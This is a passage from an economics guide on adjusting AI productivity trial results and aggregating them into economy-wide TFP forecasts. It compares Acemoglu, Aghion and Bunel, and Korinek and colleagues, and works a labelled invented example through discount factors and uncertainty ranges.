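The forecaster should start from the date when participants used the model, which for the customer-support agents was about two years before the study came out. The next step requires a yearly rate of improvement from people doing similar work. For a mix of office tasks, Merali's 8 percent is the best available figure. The forecaster should not use the length of tasks that models can complete, because it doesn't measure this improvement.

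The rate applies to the time that people still need with AI:

new saving = 1 − (1 − old saving) × (1 − yearly rate)^years

If a tool saved 20 percent of the time in a trial, three years of progress at 8 percent raise the saving to 1 − 0.80 × 0.92^3, or 38 percent. The adjustment factor is 38 ÷ 20, or 1.9. It depends heavily on where the trial started:

| Saved in the trial | After three years at 4% a year | After three years at 8% a year |
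|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 20% | 29% | 38% |
| 40% | 47% | 53% |

The top row is suspect because it doubles or triples the original result. A tool may have saved only 10 percent because most of the task is waiting for a colleague, and a better model won't shorten the wait. For chatbots and office work, a yearly rate of 4 percent, with a range from 0 to 8, seems sensible. This is a judgement, set deliberately below Merali's estimate because people without AI may have inflated that figure.

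Researchers can measure the gain from better models since an old trial by repeating its tasks with a current model. The repeat can compare the old model with the new one, as METR's pilot did, so it doesn't need a group working without AI, which many programmers now refuse to do. If the original tool saved 20 percent of the time and people take a quarter less time with the new model than with the old one, the total saving is 1 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 40 percent. Future progress is a guess, so estimates of it need a wider range.

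New tools also lead people to take on extra tasks of little value. METR therefore distinguishes three gains: the speed gain on the tasks people used to do, the speed gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. Forecasts of output should use the old mix of tasks unless there is evidence of what the new work is worth.

Reorganisation is harder to adjust for because nobody has measured how much it adds to the gain from AI. Leaving it out assumes that it adds nothing, so the forecaster should state a probability instead. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30 percent chance that redesigned work will increase the gain by 50 percent within ten years, and otherwise expects no effect. The gain should then be multiplied by (0.3 × 1.5) + (0.7 × 1), or 1.15. For a forecast two years ahead, the factor should be 1 or slightly less, to allow for the cost of reorganising.

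A forecaster can easily count the same improvement twice. If the pass-through factor already allows for firms moving staff to the slow stages of production, the reorganisation factor should not include that gain again. Merali's yearly rate may also include people getting better at using AI, which overlaps with any allowance for training. If a trial tested a current model in a firm that had already rebuilt its work around AI, the factors for better models and reorganisation should both be close to 1 in a forecast of the present. This holds even if the gains from reorganisation are large, because the trial result already includes them.

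## Turning gains per task into economy-wide productivity

A corrected trial result shows roughly how much AI saves on one kind of work in ordinary firms. The effect on a whole economy also depends on how much of that work there is and how much of it people do with AI. Most published forecasts multiply these three quantities. Two well-known forecasts from 2024 both do this, but their results differ by a factor of ten because they use different inputs.

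### The formula

TFP gain = exposed share × adoption share × saving per task × labour share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could speed up or perform. The adoption share is the fraction of that work actually done with AI. The saving is the fraction of labour cost that AI removes from each task, and the labour share is the part of the task's total cost that goes to workers.

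Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent. For every $100 that the economy produces:

- Exposed tasks account for $20.
- Firms do 23 percent of those tasks with AI, or $4.60 worth.
- Labour makes up 53.5 percent of that cost, or $2.46.
- AI saves 27 percent of the labour, or $0.66.

The economy can then make the same things with $0.66 less of labour, or use that labour to make about 0.66 percent more.

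The formula uses cost savings, but most trials measure time savings. Suppose AI saves 27 percent of an hour of labor that costs a firm $50, a saving of $13.50. If the firm pays $3.50 for the AI and for connecting it to its records, the net saving is $10, or 20 percent.

### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication uses a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a task becomes 1 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 1 percent multiplied by spending on that task as a share of GDP. If the task accounts for a tenth of GDP, TFP rises by 0.1 percent.

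When a task becomes cheaper, firms and customers rearrange what they do. Hulten showed that a forecaster can ignore this rearrangement if the change is small and the economy is efficient. In an efficient economy, the last hour of work is worth about the same everywhere, so moving an hour from one job to another adds almost nothing to output.

For larger changes, the answer depends on how the forecaster measures the saving. Economists often use log points, the natural logarithm of the old time or cost divided by the new one, because they give the same figure whether the saving is stated as less time or more output. A 40 percent cut in time is ln(1 ÷ 0.6), or 0.51 log points, and the equivalent 67 percent rise in output per hour is ln(1.67), also 0.51.

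| Log points | Time or cost per task | Output for the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% less | 11% more |
| 0.30 | 26% less | 35% more |
| 0.45 | 36% less | 57% more |
| 0.80 | 55% less | 123% more |
| 1.60 | 80% less | 395% more |

Suppose one task makes up a tenth of all costs and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which means extra work on one task is a poor replacement for work on another. The next table compares the true rise in output with the formula's estimate on each scale.

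| Fall in the task's cost | Formula with percentages | True rise in output | Formula with log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 27% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 9.9% | 15.2% | 25.9% |

For savings as small as those in most trials, it hardly matters whether they are measured in percentages or log points. For a 90 percent saving, using percentages understates the productivity gain because it assumes that nobody does more of the task when it gets cheaper, while using log points overstates the gain because it assumes that the task keeps its share of spending however cheap it gets.

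The theorem also fails when there are monopolies, taxes or unemployment, because an hour of work is then worth more in some parts of the economy than in others. If workers displaced by AI spend a year looking for a job, the economy loses a year of their output, and the formula omits that loss. It also omits new products and faster research.

Some forecasters lower their estimates further because workers may move from industries that AI has made more productive to ones where productivity grows slowly. Economists call this drag Baumol's growth disease. It is real, but the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief show in the *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”* that the economy-wide gains would be even smaller if workers stayed where they were. The fast-growing industries would have to cut their prices even further to sell the extra output, and the fall in its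 value would outweigh the benefit of producing more.

### Acemoglu's 0.66 percent

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Acemoglu takes his exposed share from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how much of the suitable work would be worth automating within ten years. This estimate is a weak basis for a forecast about chatbots, because a company usually has to train product-inspection software on its own images, whereas an office worker can start using a chatbot the same day.

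The 27 percent saving is the average of a 40 percent cut in writing time, from Noy and Zhang's trial, and a 14 percent rise in customer support output per hour, from an early version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study. Converted to log points, a common scale, these gains are 0.51 and 0.13, which average 0.32. Using 0.32 in the formula raises the forecast from 0.66 to 0.79 percent, so mixing the two scales made little difference to the forecast.

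Acemoglu adjusted for the choice of tasks because, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises, the trials mostly covered work that is fairly easy for AI, and more complex tasks that depend on context will be harder. This adjustment lowers the forecast to 0.53 percent, about four fifths of the original. The formula has no separate term for selective publication, unusual firms or the support participants received, so any correction for those must be made to the saving before it is multiplied.

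*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists both of Acemoglu's low figures. To be conservative, it assumes a gain of only 0.265 percent for an AI that affects growth much as earlier information technology did.

### Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose a higher value than Acemoglu for every input. The trial evidence explains little of the disagreement. The table starts with Acemoglu's forecast and replaces some of its inputs with Aghion and Bunel's.

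| Input replaced | Ten-year TFP gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Labour share only | 0.71% |
| Saving per task only | 0.98% |
| Adoption share only | 1.4% |
| Exposed share only | 2.0% |
| Exposed share and adoption share | 4.3% |
| All four | 6.8% |

The MIT Stone Center gives the ratios between the estimates' inputs as 3.0 for exposure, 2.2 for adoption, 1.5 for the saving per task and 1.07 for the labour share. On a log scale, exposure and adoption account for 80 percent of the gap between the estimates. The saving per task accounts for 17 percent, so even a perfect trial would have removed only about a sixth of the gap.

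An exposed share of 60 percent treats nearly all office work as suitable for AI, since management, professional, sales and office occupations employ 62.4 percent of American workers. Whether 60 percent is too high depends on how exposure is defined. A lawyer's work may count as exposed because AI could help with some part of it, even if far less than half of the lawyer's hours go to tasks that AI could do twice as fast.

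The adoption share could exceed 23 percent because AI keeps getting cheaper and more capable, so a task that was not worth automating in 2024 may be worth it in 2030. But Acemoglu's 23 percent is the share that would be profitable to automate. Using it as the adoption share assumes that every firm automates those tasks within ten years, and firms need more than a profitable opportunity to change how they work.

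A third forecast falls between these two but is much closer to Acemoglu's. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) estimates that AI could substantially affect 40 percent of GDP and that TFP will be 1.5 percent higher by 2035. Its model is more detailed than the formula, with AI's contribution to annual growth peaking at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. But dividing 1.5 by 0.40 gives a gain of 3.8 percent on the exposed share of GDP, close to the 3.3 percent from multiplying Acemoglu's last three inputs. Almost all of the difference between this forecast and Acemoglu's therefore corresponds to the larger exposed share.

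### Seven trials and one assumption

Filippucci, Gal and Schief show more of their working than most forecasters. They collected seven studies to choose a saving per task for their own forecast:

| Study | Result as reported | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 15% more output | +15% |
| Copilot programming exercise | 56% less time | +126% |
| Professional writing | 40% less time | +67% |
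| Consulting tasks that suited GPT-4 | 39% gain | +39% |
| Writing and reading tasks, British adults | 29% less time | +41% |
| Copilot at three firms | 26% more output | +26% |
| Programming at Ant Group in China | 0.53 log points | +70% |

The reported gains average 37 percent, or 31 percent without the three programming studies. Filippucci and colleagues settled on 30 percent. They left out programming because its gains are unusually large and imprecise, which is a sensible correction for the choice of tasks. They call 30 percent conservative because the non-programming results average 41 percent when all are expressed as output per hour.

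The 30 percent figure is conservative only if the trials are a fair sample. The consulting result measures the quality of the answers rather than the number produced, and it covers only tasks that the researchers knew GPT-4 could handle. Coupé and Wu's pooled estimates are well below 30 percent, ranging from 7 to 17 percent depending on the correction for selective publication. Filippucci and colleagues have one good argument in their favour, that newer models may save more than the ones in these studies.

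### Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios

The most recent of these estimates come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic published in September through its research institute. The paper gives three scenarios for the start of 2030 but no probabilities, so it would be wrong to quote the middle one as its forecast.

Their inputs have slightly different definitions. The exposed share is a share of all work, weighted by pay, and the adoption share is the fraction of individual jobs, such as a single contract review, done with AI. The saving is measured in log points.

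| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Adoption share | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Saving in log points | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.0072 | 0.0324 | 0.144 |
| TFP gain in the full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

The full model allows for the limits of Hulten's theorem. In the extreme scenario, the product of 0.144 log points would mean 15.5 percent more output from the same inputs. The full model gives 13.4 percent, even though it includes a small gain from faster research, because slow tasks hold back the rest, as in the weak-link model.

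These gains build up over six years from 2024, while the other two forecasts cover ten. The MIT Stone Center converts them all to yearly rates: 0.07 percentage points for Acemoglu, 0.68 for Aghion and Bunel, and 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 for the three scenarios. Even the modest scenario therefore has a higher yearly rate than Acemoglu's forecast, although their totals are almost the same.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates of exposure and adoption in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues put exposure at 14 percent, based on the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already make significant use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Tasks that Claude only assists with count at half weight. They put adoption at 10 percent of exposed tasks, so AI was doing or helping with 1.4 percent of all work.

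The exposed shares for 2030 cover the range of expert ratings of what AI could feasibly do. The adoption shares assume AI will spread more slowly than the recent growth in chatbot use suggests, because earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to reach most firms.

Forecasts are easier to compare by the fraction of the economy's work done with AI, which is exposure multiplied by adoption. That fraction is 4 percent in the modest scenario, close to Acemoglu's 4.6 percent. It is 30 percent in the extreme scenario, the same as in Aghion and Bunel's forecast, though they allow more years to reach it. From 1.4 percent in 2026, the fraction would have to triple to reach the modest scenario and grow more than twentyfold to reach the extreme one. If the extreme scenario is implausible, so is the 6.8 percent forecast, regardless of the trial results.

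Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. The median answers imply an exposed share of 0.44, an adoption share of 0.40 and a saving of 0.44 log points by 2030, which puts TFP a little above the substantial scenario. The public has no special knowledge of these numbers, and the answers vary widely. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on a task that suits it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half.

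### Trials and conversations with Claude

The scenarios begin in mid-2026 with savings of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45 log points. Korinek and colleagues base this range on trials and on evidence from leading firms, including the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues.

The 15 percent gain in customer support is only 0.14 log points, about half the lowest starting value. The GitHub results are 1.03 log points for commits and 0.26 for released software, so a saving of 0.30 to 0.45 is much closer to the gain in released software than to the gain in commits. Korinek and colleagues describe the values as "all-in gains" but list no separate corrections for selective publication, unusual firms or lost output, so forecasters who want those corrections have to make them.

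The saving then stays at 0.30 in the modest scenario and rises to 0.45 and 0.80 in the other two. At 0.80, a task would take less than half as much labour as it did without AI.

Korinek and colleagues compare their starting values with a much larger estimate of 1.6 log points, which Tamkin and McCrory made at Anthropic in 2025. McCrory also co-wrote the scenarios. Tamkin and McCrory had Claude read 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, AI cut the time by about 80 percent, which is equivalent to 1.6 log points.

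This method covers far more kinds of work than any trial, but nobody measured how long the tasks take without AI. Claude had to guess, much as METR's programmers had to guess their own savings, and the programmers guessed badly. The conversations also include only tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, and they leave out any time spent later checking or correcting the answer. These last two problems make the saving look larger than it would be across all exposed work.

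In the substantial scenario, replacing 0.45 with 1.6 would raise the product from 0.032 to 0.115 log points. Korinek and colleagues describe their starting values as about a quarter of the conversation-based estimate, and the exact range is 19 to 28 percent. The discount is sensible but rests on judgement, because no study has compared Claude's estimates with measured times for the same people and tasks across ordinary office work.

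### Why GDP rises more than TFP

The scenarios are now better known for their GDP effects, which are about two to three times as large as their TFP effects.

| Compared with no AI, 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

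Most of the difference comes from extra capital. When AI takes over a task completely, the firm stops paying wages for it and pays for computing instead. The economy then needs more chips and data centres, even if the firm saves hardly any money by switching. In the modest scenario, capital earns 40 percent of income, so

GDP gain = 0.7 + (0.40 × 2.3) = 1.6 percent

In the extreme scenario, AI does 90 percent of its tasks without a worker, so the demand for capital is far larger. Unemployment offsets part of the gain, because people looking for work produce nothing.

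A GDP gain of 8.3 percent does not make people 8.3 percent better off, because somebody has to save or borrow to pay for the extra capital, such as data centres, whose equipment wears out within years. The size of the gain also depends on how readily investors supply the money. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns, and they note that saving at past rates would provide less than this over five years. They justify the assumption by pointing out that companies can raise money worldwide for computing capacity and build it in a year or two.

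Acemoglu's 0.66 percent and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent are TFP forecasts, so the comparable figures are 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent. Comparing 32 percent with 0.66 percent makes the disagreement look more than twice as wide as it is. The same confusion affects how forecasts are grouped. Korinek and colleagues list the Penn Wharton estimate among the forecasts that match their substantial scenario, but its GDP gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 is closer to their modest one.

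Faster research adds little in Korinek and colleagues' model. If AI raises GDP by 5 percent and research gets a constant share of GDP, research funding also rises by 5 percent. That lifts total factor productivity growth from 1.00 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, because the model does not account for research speeding up AI itself.

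Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who read an early draft agreed that it might underestimate this effect but disagreed about the rest. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed.

### From firms that use AI to work done with AI

The adoption share is the easiest input to get wrong because the best-known statistics count firms or people. In late 2025, the US Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI. Those firms employed 32 percent of workers, since large firms were more likely to use it. By December 2026, about a quarter of businesses used AI, and more than 60 percent of those in computing and publishing did, according to Census figures reported by Fortune.

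A firm counts as a user whether one employee tries a chatbot or the whole staff relies on it. Suppose 30 percent of equally large firms use AI, half of the staff in those firms use it, and they use it for a quarter of the tasks that suit it. The adoption share is then

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 3.75 percent

which is an eighth of the share of firms. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly in 2026 but that most American firms used AI lightly or did not use it at all.

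Surveys of workers get closer but still overstate use. In the Gallup survey that Kemp reported, 53 percent of American employees said in the third quarter of 2026 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they used it daily. If daily users did 30 percent of their suitable tasks with AI and the other users did 5 percent, the adoption share would be

(0.16 × 0.30) + (0.37 × 0.05) = 6.7 percent

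The 30 and 5 percent are invented. The true share is probably somewhat higher than such a calculation suggests, because people whose work is more exposed to AI are more likely to use it. Korinek and colleagues' figure of 10 percent for mid-2026 is consistent with this.

The error passes straight into the forecast. With their mid-2026 exposure and the lowest saving, the formula gives a TFP gain so far of

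0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.25 percent

Firms that had adopted AI employed 32 percent of workers. Using that figure as the adoption share would raise the estimated gain to 0.8 percent, more than Acemoglu expected over ten years.

The exposed share and the adoption share must also be based on the same definition of exposed work. Adoption will be a smaller share of everything AI could conceivably help with than of the tasks for which people already use it. Combining a broad exposed share from one study with a high adoption share from another that used a narrow definition therefore inflates the result, even when both numbers are correct. For 2030, 4 to 12 percent of all work being done with AI seems a sensible central range, though this is a judgement. The range runs from the modest scenario to the substantial one. A forecast that relies on 30 percent needs a reason to expect firms to change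 so quickly.

### The contribution of software engineering

Another approach is to estimate one occupation at a time, starting where the evidence is best. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect that comes through software engineering, using share prices instead of a trial. If investors expect AI to make a software company's engineers more productive, the company's shares should be worth more, so changes in share prices are evidence of the gain that investors expect. The Russian trade publication Открытые системы (2026) reports an expected gain in developers' productivity of 32.6 percent in *Ожидаемый рост производительности труда разработчиков от ИИ — 32,6%*.

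That is 0.28 log points, slightly more than the 26 percent that Cui and colleagues measured with much older tools. Computer and mathematical workers earn about 2 percent of US GDP. If all of them gained as much as developers, the direct effect on TFP would be

0.02 × 0.28 = 0.56 percent

Software developers are only part of that group, so the figure is an upper limit. If they earn half of the group's pay, the gain is 0.28 percent. Even that is more than two fifths of the gain Acemoglu expected for the whole economy over ten years.

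The calculation omits the formula's labour share because the 2 percent consists entirely of pay, so multiplying by the labour share would count it twice. It also omits the share of tasks that suit AI and the share of developers who use it, because the 32.6 percent is an expected average for all of developers' work and already accounts for both.

Share prices have the advantage that investors lose money when they are wrong. But the prices reflect what investors expect, which may never happen. They also reflect what a company's owners will gain, which can be less than the economy gains if the company charges its customers less, or more if it takes business from rivals. The 32.6 percent is therefore useful as a check on the trials of programmers, but adding it to an economy-wide forecast that already includes programming would count those gains twice.

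## A worked forecast from one trial result

In this invented example, a trial in mid-2026 found that office staff took 30 percent less time to write reports with an AI tool, with a standard error of 9 percentage points. These numbers are typical of published trials. A forecaster wants to know how much such tools will have raised total factor productivity (TFP) by the start of 2030.

For the rest of the economy, the forecaster uses an exposed share of 0.3, an adoption share of 0.4 and a labour share of 0.6, as Korinek and colleagues do in their substantial scenario. With no adjustments, the aggregation formula gives

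0.3 × 0.4 × 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.0216, or 2.16 percent

This assumes that AI saves as much on every exposed task as it did on the reports, and that the tool costs almost nothing.

### From 2.16 percent to 0.42 percent

The forecaster now applies four adjustment factors to the saving.

| Adjustment | Factor | Saving per task | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 2.16% |
| Luck and selective publication | 0.7 | 21% | 1.51% |
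| Which firms, workers and tasks were studied | 0.8 | 16.8% | 1.21% |
| How well employers introduce the tool | 0.7 | 11.8% | 0.85% |
| How much saved time becomes finished output | 0.5 | 5.9% | 0.42% |

None of the factors is extreme, but together they multiply to 0.196, so less than a fifth of the original gain is left.

The publication factor has the firmest basis because it comes from the shrinkage formula. With a prior mean of 10 percent and a prior SD of 10 points, a result of 30 percent with a standard error of 9 points shrinks to 21 percent, which is 0.7 of the original. The prior SD is the weakest assumption. If true savings vary by only 5 points between tools, the factor is 0.49, and if they vary by 20 points, it is 0.89. A range of 0.5 to 0.9 covers both. Founders Pledge's *Replicability and Generalisability*, which summarises a guide by Bettle (2023) for people who compare charities,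 suggests a factor of 0.5 to 0.6 for a typical trial. That is a slightly larger discount, but many of the programmes Founders Pledge assesses have only a few studies behind them.

The 0.8 for firms, workers and tasks is close to the 0.75 that Allcott's data on energy-saving letters imply. Those data are excellent, but applying them to office software is a judgement, and so is the range of 0.6 to 1.0.

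The factor of 0.7 for introduction is mostly judgement. The Danish survey supports a loss of only 4 to 12 percent when some employers do not encourage chatbot use. A factor of 0.7 assumes that the people in the trial also had training and technical help that most firms will not provide. The range of 0.5 to 1.0 covers both a much worse introduction and one as good as the trial's.

The table's factor of 0.5 for finished output is close to the product of two estimates. The weak-link example gave a factor of 0.88 for a modest gain on one task. A comparison of two surveys suggested that nearly half of saved time goes into leisure at work, which leaves a factor of 0.54. Multiplying the two gives 0.48. Neither factor was measured on people writing reports, so the range is wide, from 0.3 to 0.8.

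The last two factors are on the cautious side. Another forecaster could reasonably choose 0.85 for the firms and workers, 0.85 for introduction and 0.7 for finished output, and would get a TFP gain of 0.76 percent from the same trial.

### Competitors and better models

The market factor is 1 in this example because the trial timed reports that staff had to write anyway. Raising the factor from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the TFP gain only from 0.38 to 0.47 percent.

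Displacement would matter more if the trial had measured something that firms or workers compete for. To account for jobs that a programme takes from other people, 2014 cost-benefit guidance from the Greater Manchester Combined Authority, a group of English local councils, multiplies the gain by 0.55 for subsidies to employers and by 0.8 for job-search help and training. These factors would lower the 0.42 percent to 0.23 and 0.34 percent. The French trial of job-search help implied a factor of only 0.16, so official values can be far too high.

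Better models have a larger effect. Before the output factor, the saving was 11.8 percent, so people still needed 88.2 percent of the original time. If that time falls by 4 percent a year for the three and a half years to the start of 2030, the saving becomes

1 − 0.882 × 0.96^3.5 = 23.5 percent

which is double the earlier figure. Half of it becomes output, and the TFP gain rises to about 0.85 percent. With no improvement in the models it stays at 0.42, and with improvement of 8 percent a year it reaches 1.2 percent. A forecaster who expects steady progress should therefore give 0.85 as the central estimate for 2030, and keep 0.42 for the case in which the tools stay as they were in the trial.

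### How wide the range should be

If all four factors are at the bottom of their ranges, they multiply to 0.045 and the TFP gain is 0.10 percent. If all are at the top, they multiply to 0.72 and the gain is 1.6 percent. (These figures leave out better models. If task times fall by 4 percent a year, they become about 0.37 and 2.1 percent.)

Results that extreme are unlikely if the factors are independent. Suppose each factor has a one in ten chance of being below its range and the same chance of being above it. The chance that all four are below is then one in 10,000.

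A forecaster can work out a more useful range by hand. The middle of each range, on a log scale, is the square root of the bottom times the top. The four middles are 0.67, 0.77, 0.71 and 0.49, which give a TFP gain of 0.39 percent. The top of each range is then 1.34, 1.29, 1.41 and 1.63 times its middle. If the uncertainty in each factor follows a bell curve on the log scale, these ratios combine as

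combined ratio = exp √[(ln 1.34)² + (ln 1.29)² + (ln 1.41)² + (ln 1.63)²] = 2.05

Dividing and multiplying 0.39 by 2.05 gives a range of 0.19 to 0.80 percent, with an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. When the factors move together, the range widens:

| Relationship between the factors | 80 percent range for the TFP gain |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.19% to 0.80% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 0.13% to 1.2% |
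| Perfectly correlated | 0.10% to 1.6% |

Some correlation is likely. An employer who gives staff no training may also give them nothing useful to do with the time they save, which would lower both the introduction factor and the output factor. The forecaster's outlook also affects every factor, since an enthusiast will tend to choose high values. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that two errors of 20 percent in the same direction make the product 44 percent too high. With four such errors, it is 107 percent too high. The middle row of the table is therefore a safer choice than the first.

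Errors can also cancel. If a forecaster attributes a gap to selective publication when it was due to unusual firms, the factor for publication will be too low and the factor for firms too high, but their product may be about right.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the British finance ministry's guide to judging spending proposals, recommends a central estimate with a range for ordinary cases. For costly and risky ones, it mentions Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result. The method can handle ranges of any shape, but someone still has to choose the ranges and decide how closely the inputs move together.

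The guide also recommends switching values, which are the input values at which a conclusion changes. For example, for this trial to support a TFP gain of 1 percent without better models, and with the other three factors unchanged, the output factor would have to be 1.18. Every hour saved would then have to produce more than an hour's worth of extra output, so anyone claiming a 1 percent gain has to defend a different value for at least one of the other inputs.

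All these ranges hold exposure and adoption fixed. The example assumes people do 12 percent of the economy's work with AI (0.3 × 0.4). If they do only 4 percent, as in the modest scenario, the estimate falls from 0.42 percent to 0.14 percent, a bigger change than any one of the four factors makes within its range.

### One discount from past programmes

A forecaster could replace the four factors with a single ratio, the share of the effect that remained when other programmes grew, and apply it to the whole 2.16 percent. Kraft and colleagues found that tutoring effects in large American programmes were a third to a half of the overall average. This gives a TFP gain of 0.7 to 1.1 percent, about twice the itemised result.

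Most of the disagreement comes from the output factor. Kraft and colleagues measured test scores in both small and large programmes, so their ratio doesn't include anything like the loss between faster work and finished products. The other three factors multiply to 0.39, which is within the tutoring range. If the forecaster applies the tutoring ratio and then the output factor of 0.5, the gain is 0.36 to 0.54 percent, a range that includes the itemised estimate of 0.42 percent. The match is reassuring but partly luck, because slightly different factors would have put the itemised estimate outside that range.

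The result also depends heavily on the choice of past programme:

| Past programme | Share of the effect that remained | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-saving letters, early and later sites | 0.75 | 1.6% |
| Tutoring, all trials and large programmes | 0.33 to 0.5 | 0.7% to 1.1% |
| Nudges, journal and government trials | 0.16 | 0.35% |

The range from 0.35 to 1.6 percent is about as wide as the one from the itemised factors. The three ratios also measure different effects, mainly that of early sites for the letters and that of selective publication for the nudges.

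### What forecasting research says

Researchers call the itemised method decomposition. MacGregor and Armstrong tested it by asking 280 people to estimate quantities such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some guessed the answer directly, and others estimated several components and multiplied them. For car accidents, the direct guesses were wrong by a factor of 93 on average and the itemised ones by a factor of 1.9. Itemising improved five of the six estimates of very large numbers.

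Itemising made three of the four estimates of smaller numbers worse. Direct guesses of how many Argentines moved to the United States each year were off by a factor of 5, and itemised guesses were off by a factor of 47. People were no more certain of the parts than of the answer, so multiplying the parts only added error. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that itemising helps when the total is hard to guess, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts do not all go in the same direction.

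A forecast of AI's effect on TFP meets the first condition, since published estimates differ by a factor of ten. It only half meets the second, because the forecaster has evidence about selective publication and early sites but is largely guessing at the loss from introducing AI poorly. SoGive, which researches charities, decided against a long chain of discounts because it worried that multiplying many very uncertain numbers gives a very uncertain answer, and that analysts could easily count the same evidence more than once.

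In reference class forecasting, the forecaster starts from how a group of similar, finished projects turned out. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, tested it on real projects against the usual ways of predicting cost and duration, including Monte Carlo simulation, and found that it performed best on both. One explanation comes from a British study of transport schemes, *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, which classes Monte Carlo simulation as only a "semi outside view" because the project manager's assumptions still shape the inputs.

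Research on political forecasting also supports using past cases, though less directly. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. The training began with comparison to past cases but also covered other techniques, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to comparison. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* that found such comparisons among the habits most strongly associated with accurate forecasters.

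AI forecasters provide a little evidence too. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 100 yes-or-no questions with 38 sets of instructions. Telling the models to start from how often similar events had happened made them slightly more accurate, and telling them to build up a Fermi estimate (a chain of rough guesses) made them slightly less accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the models date from 2024.

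An overall ratio is useful for AI forecasts because it includes the effects of causes nobody has identified. Allcott could explain less than a third of the fall between early and late sites, and a forecaster who itemised only the known causes would have missed the rest. The drawback is the shortage of comparable cases. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, a study of Australian road projects, describes collecting enough similar projects with accurate costs as the method's main challenge. This is harder for AI forecasts, because no economy has finished adopting generative AI, whereas a road agency may have hundreds of finished roads to choose from.

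Itemising lets a forecaster fit the discount to the trial. If the invented trial had counted finished reports accepted by clients instead of minutes, the output factor would be close to 1 and the TFP gain would be 0.85 percent, even with no better models. An overall ratio would not change. Itemising also shows where forecasters disagree, which a single discount would hide. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) split up experts' predictions and found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how fast AI would improve.

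For AI, it makes sense to estimate each factor separately, then compare their product with the results of several past programmes. If the product falls outside the range of those results, the forecaster should be able to explain why.

### Reducing an overall discount as causes are removed

British government practice combines the two methods without counting a cause twice. Officials begin with an overall allowance for optimism, based on how far similar projects overran, and reduce it as they deal with specific risks. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* gives the example of an unusual construction project expected to cost £100 million. Such projects get an allowance of up to 66 percent, or £66 million. The officials then find a risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The allowance falls to £36 million and the expected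 cost rises to £110 million, so the total drops from £166 million to £146 million.

The officials had to prevent the risk, not just name it, to reduce the allowance. Similarly, a forecaster of AI gains can exclude a cause of decline only if the trial's design removed it. Suppose the forecaster starts with an overall factor of 0.4, based on tutoring, and the trial's firms were drawn at random from the supplier's customers. Unusual firms then can't explain any of the decline. If they would have accounted for a factor of 0.8, the remaining factor is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. A forecaster who only suspects that the trial's firms were unusual should keep the factor at 0.4, because the tutoring ratio already allows for that.

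### Mistakes to look for

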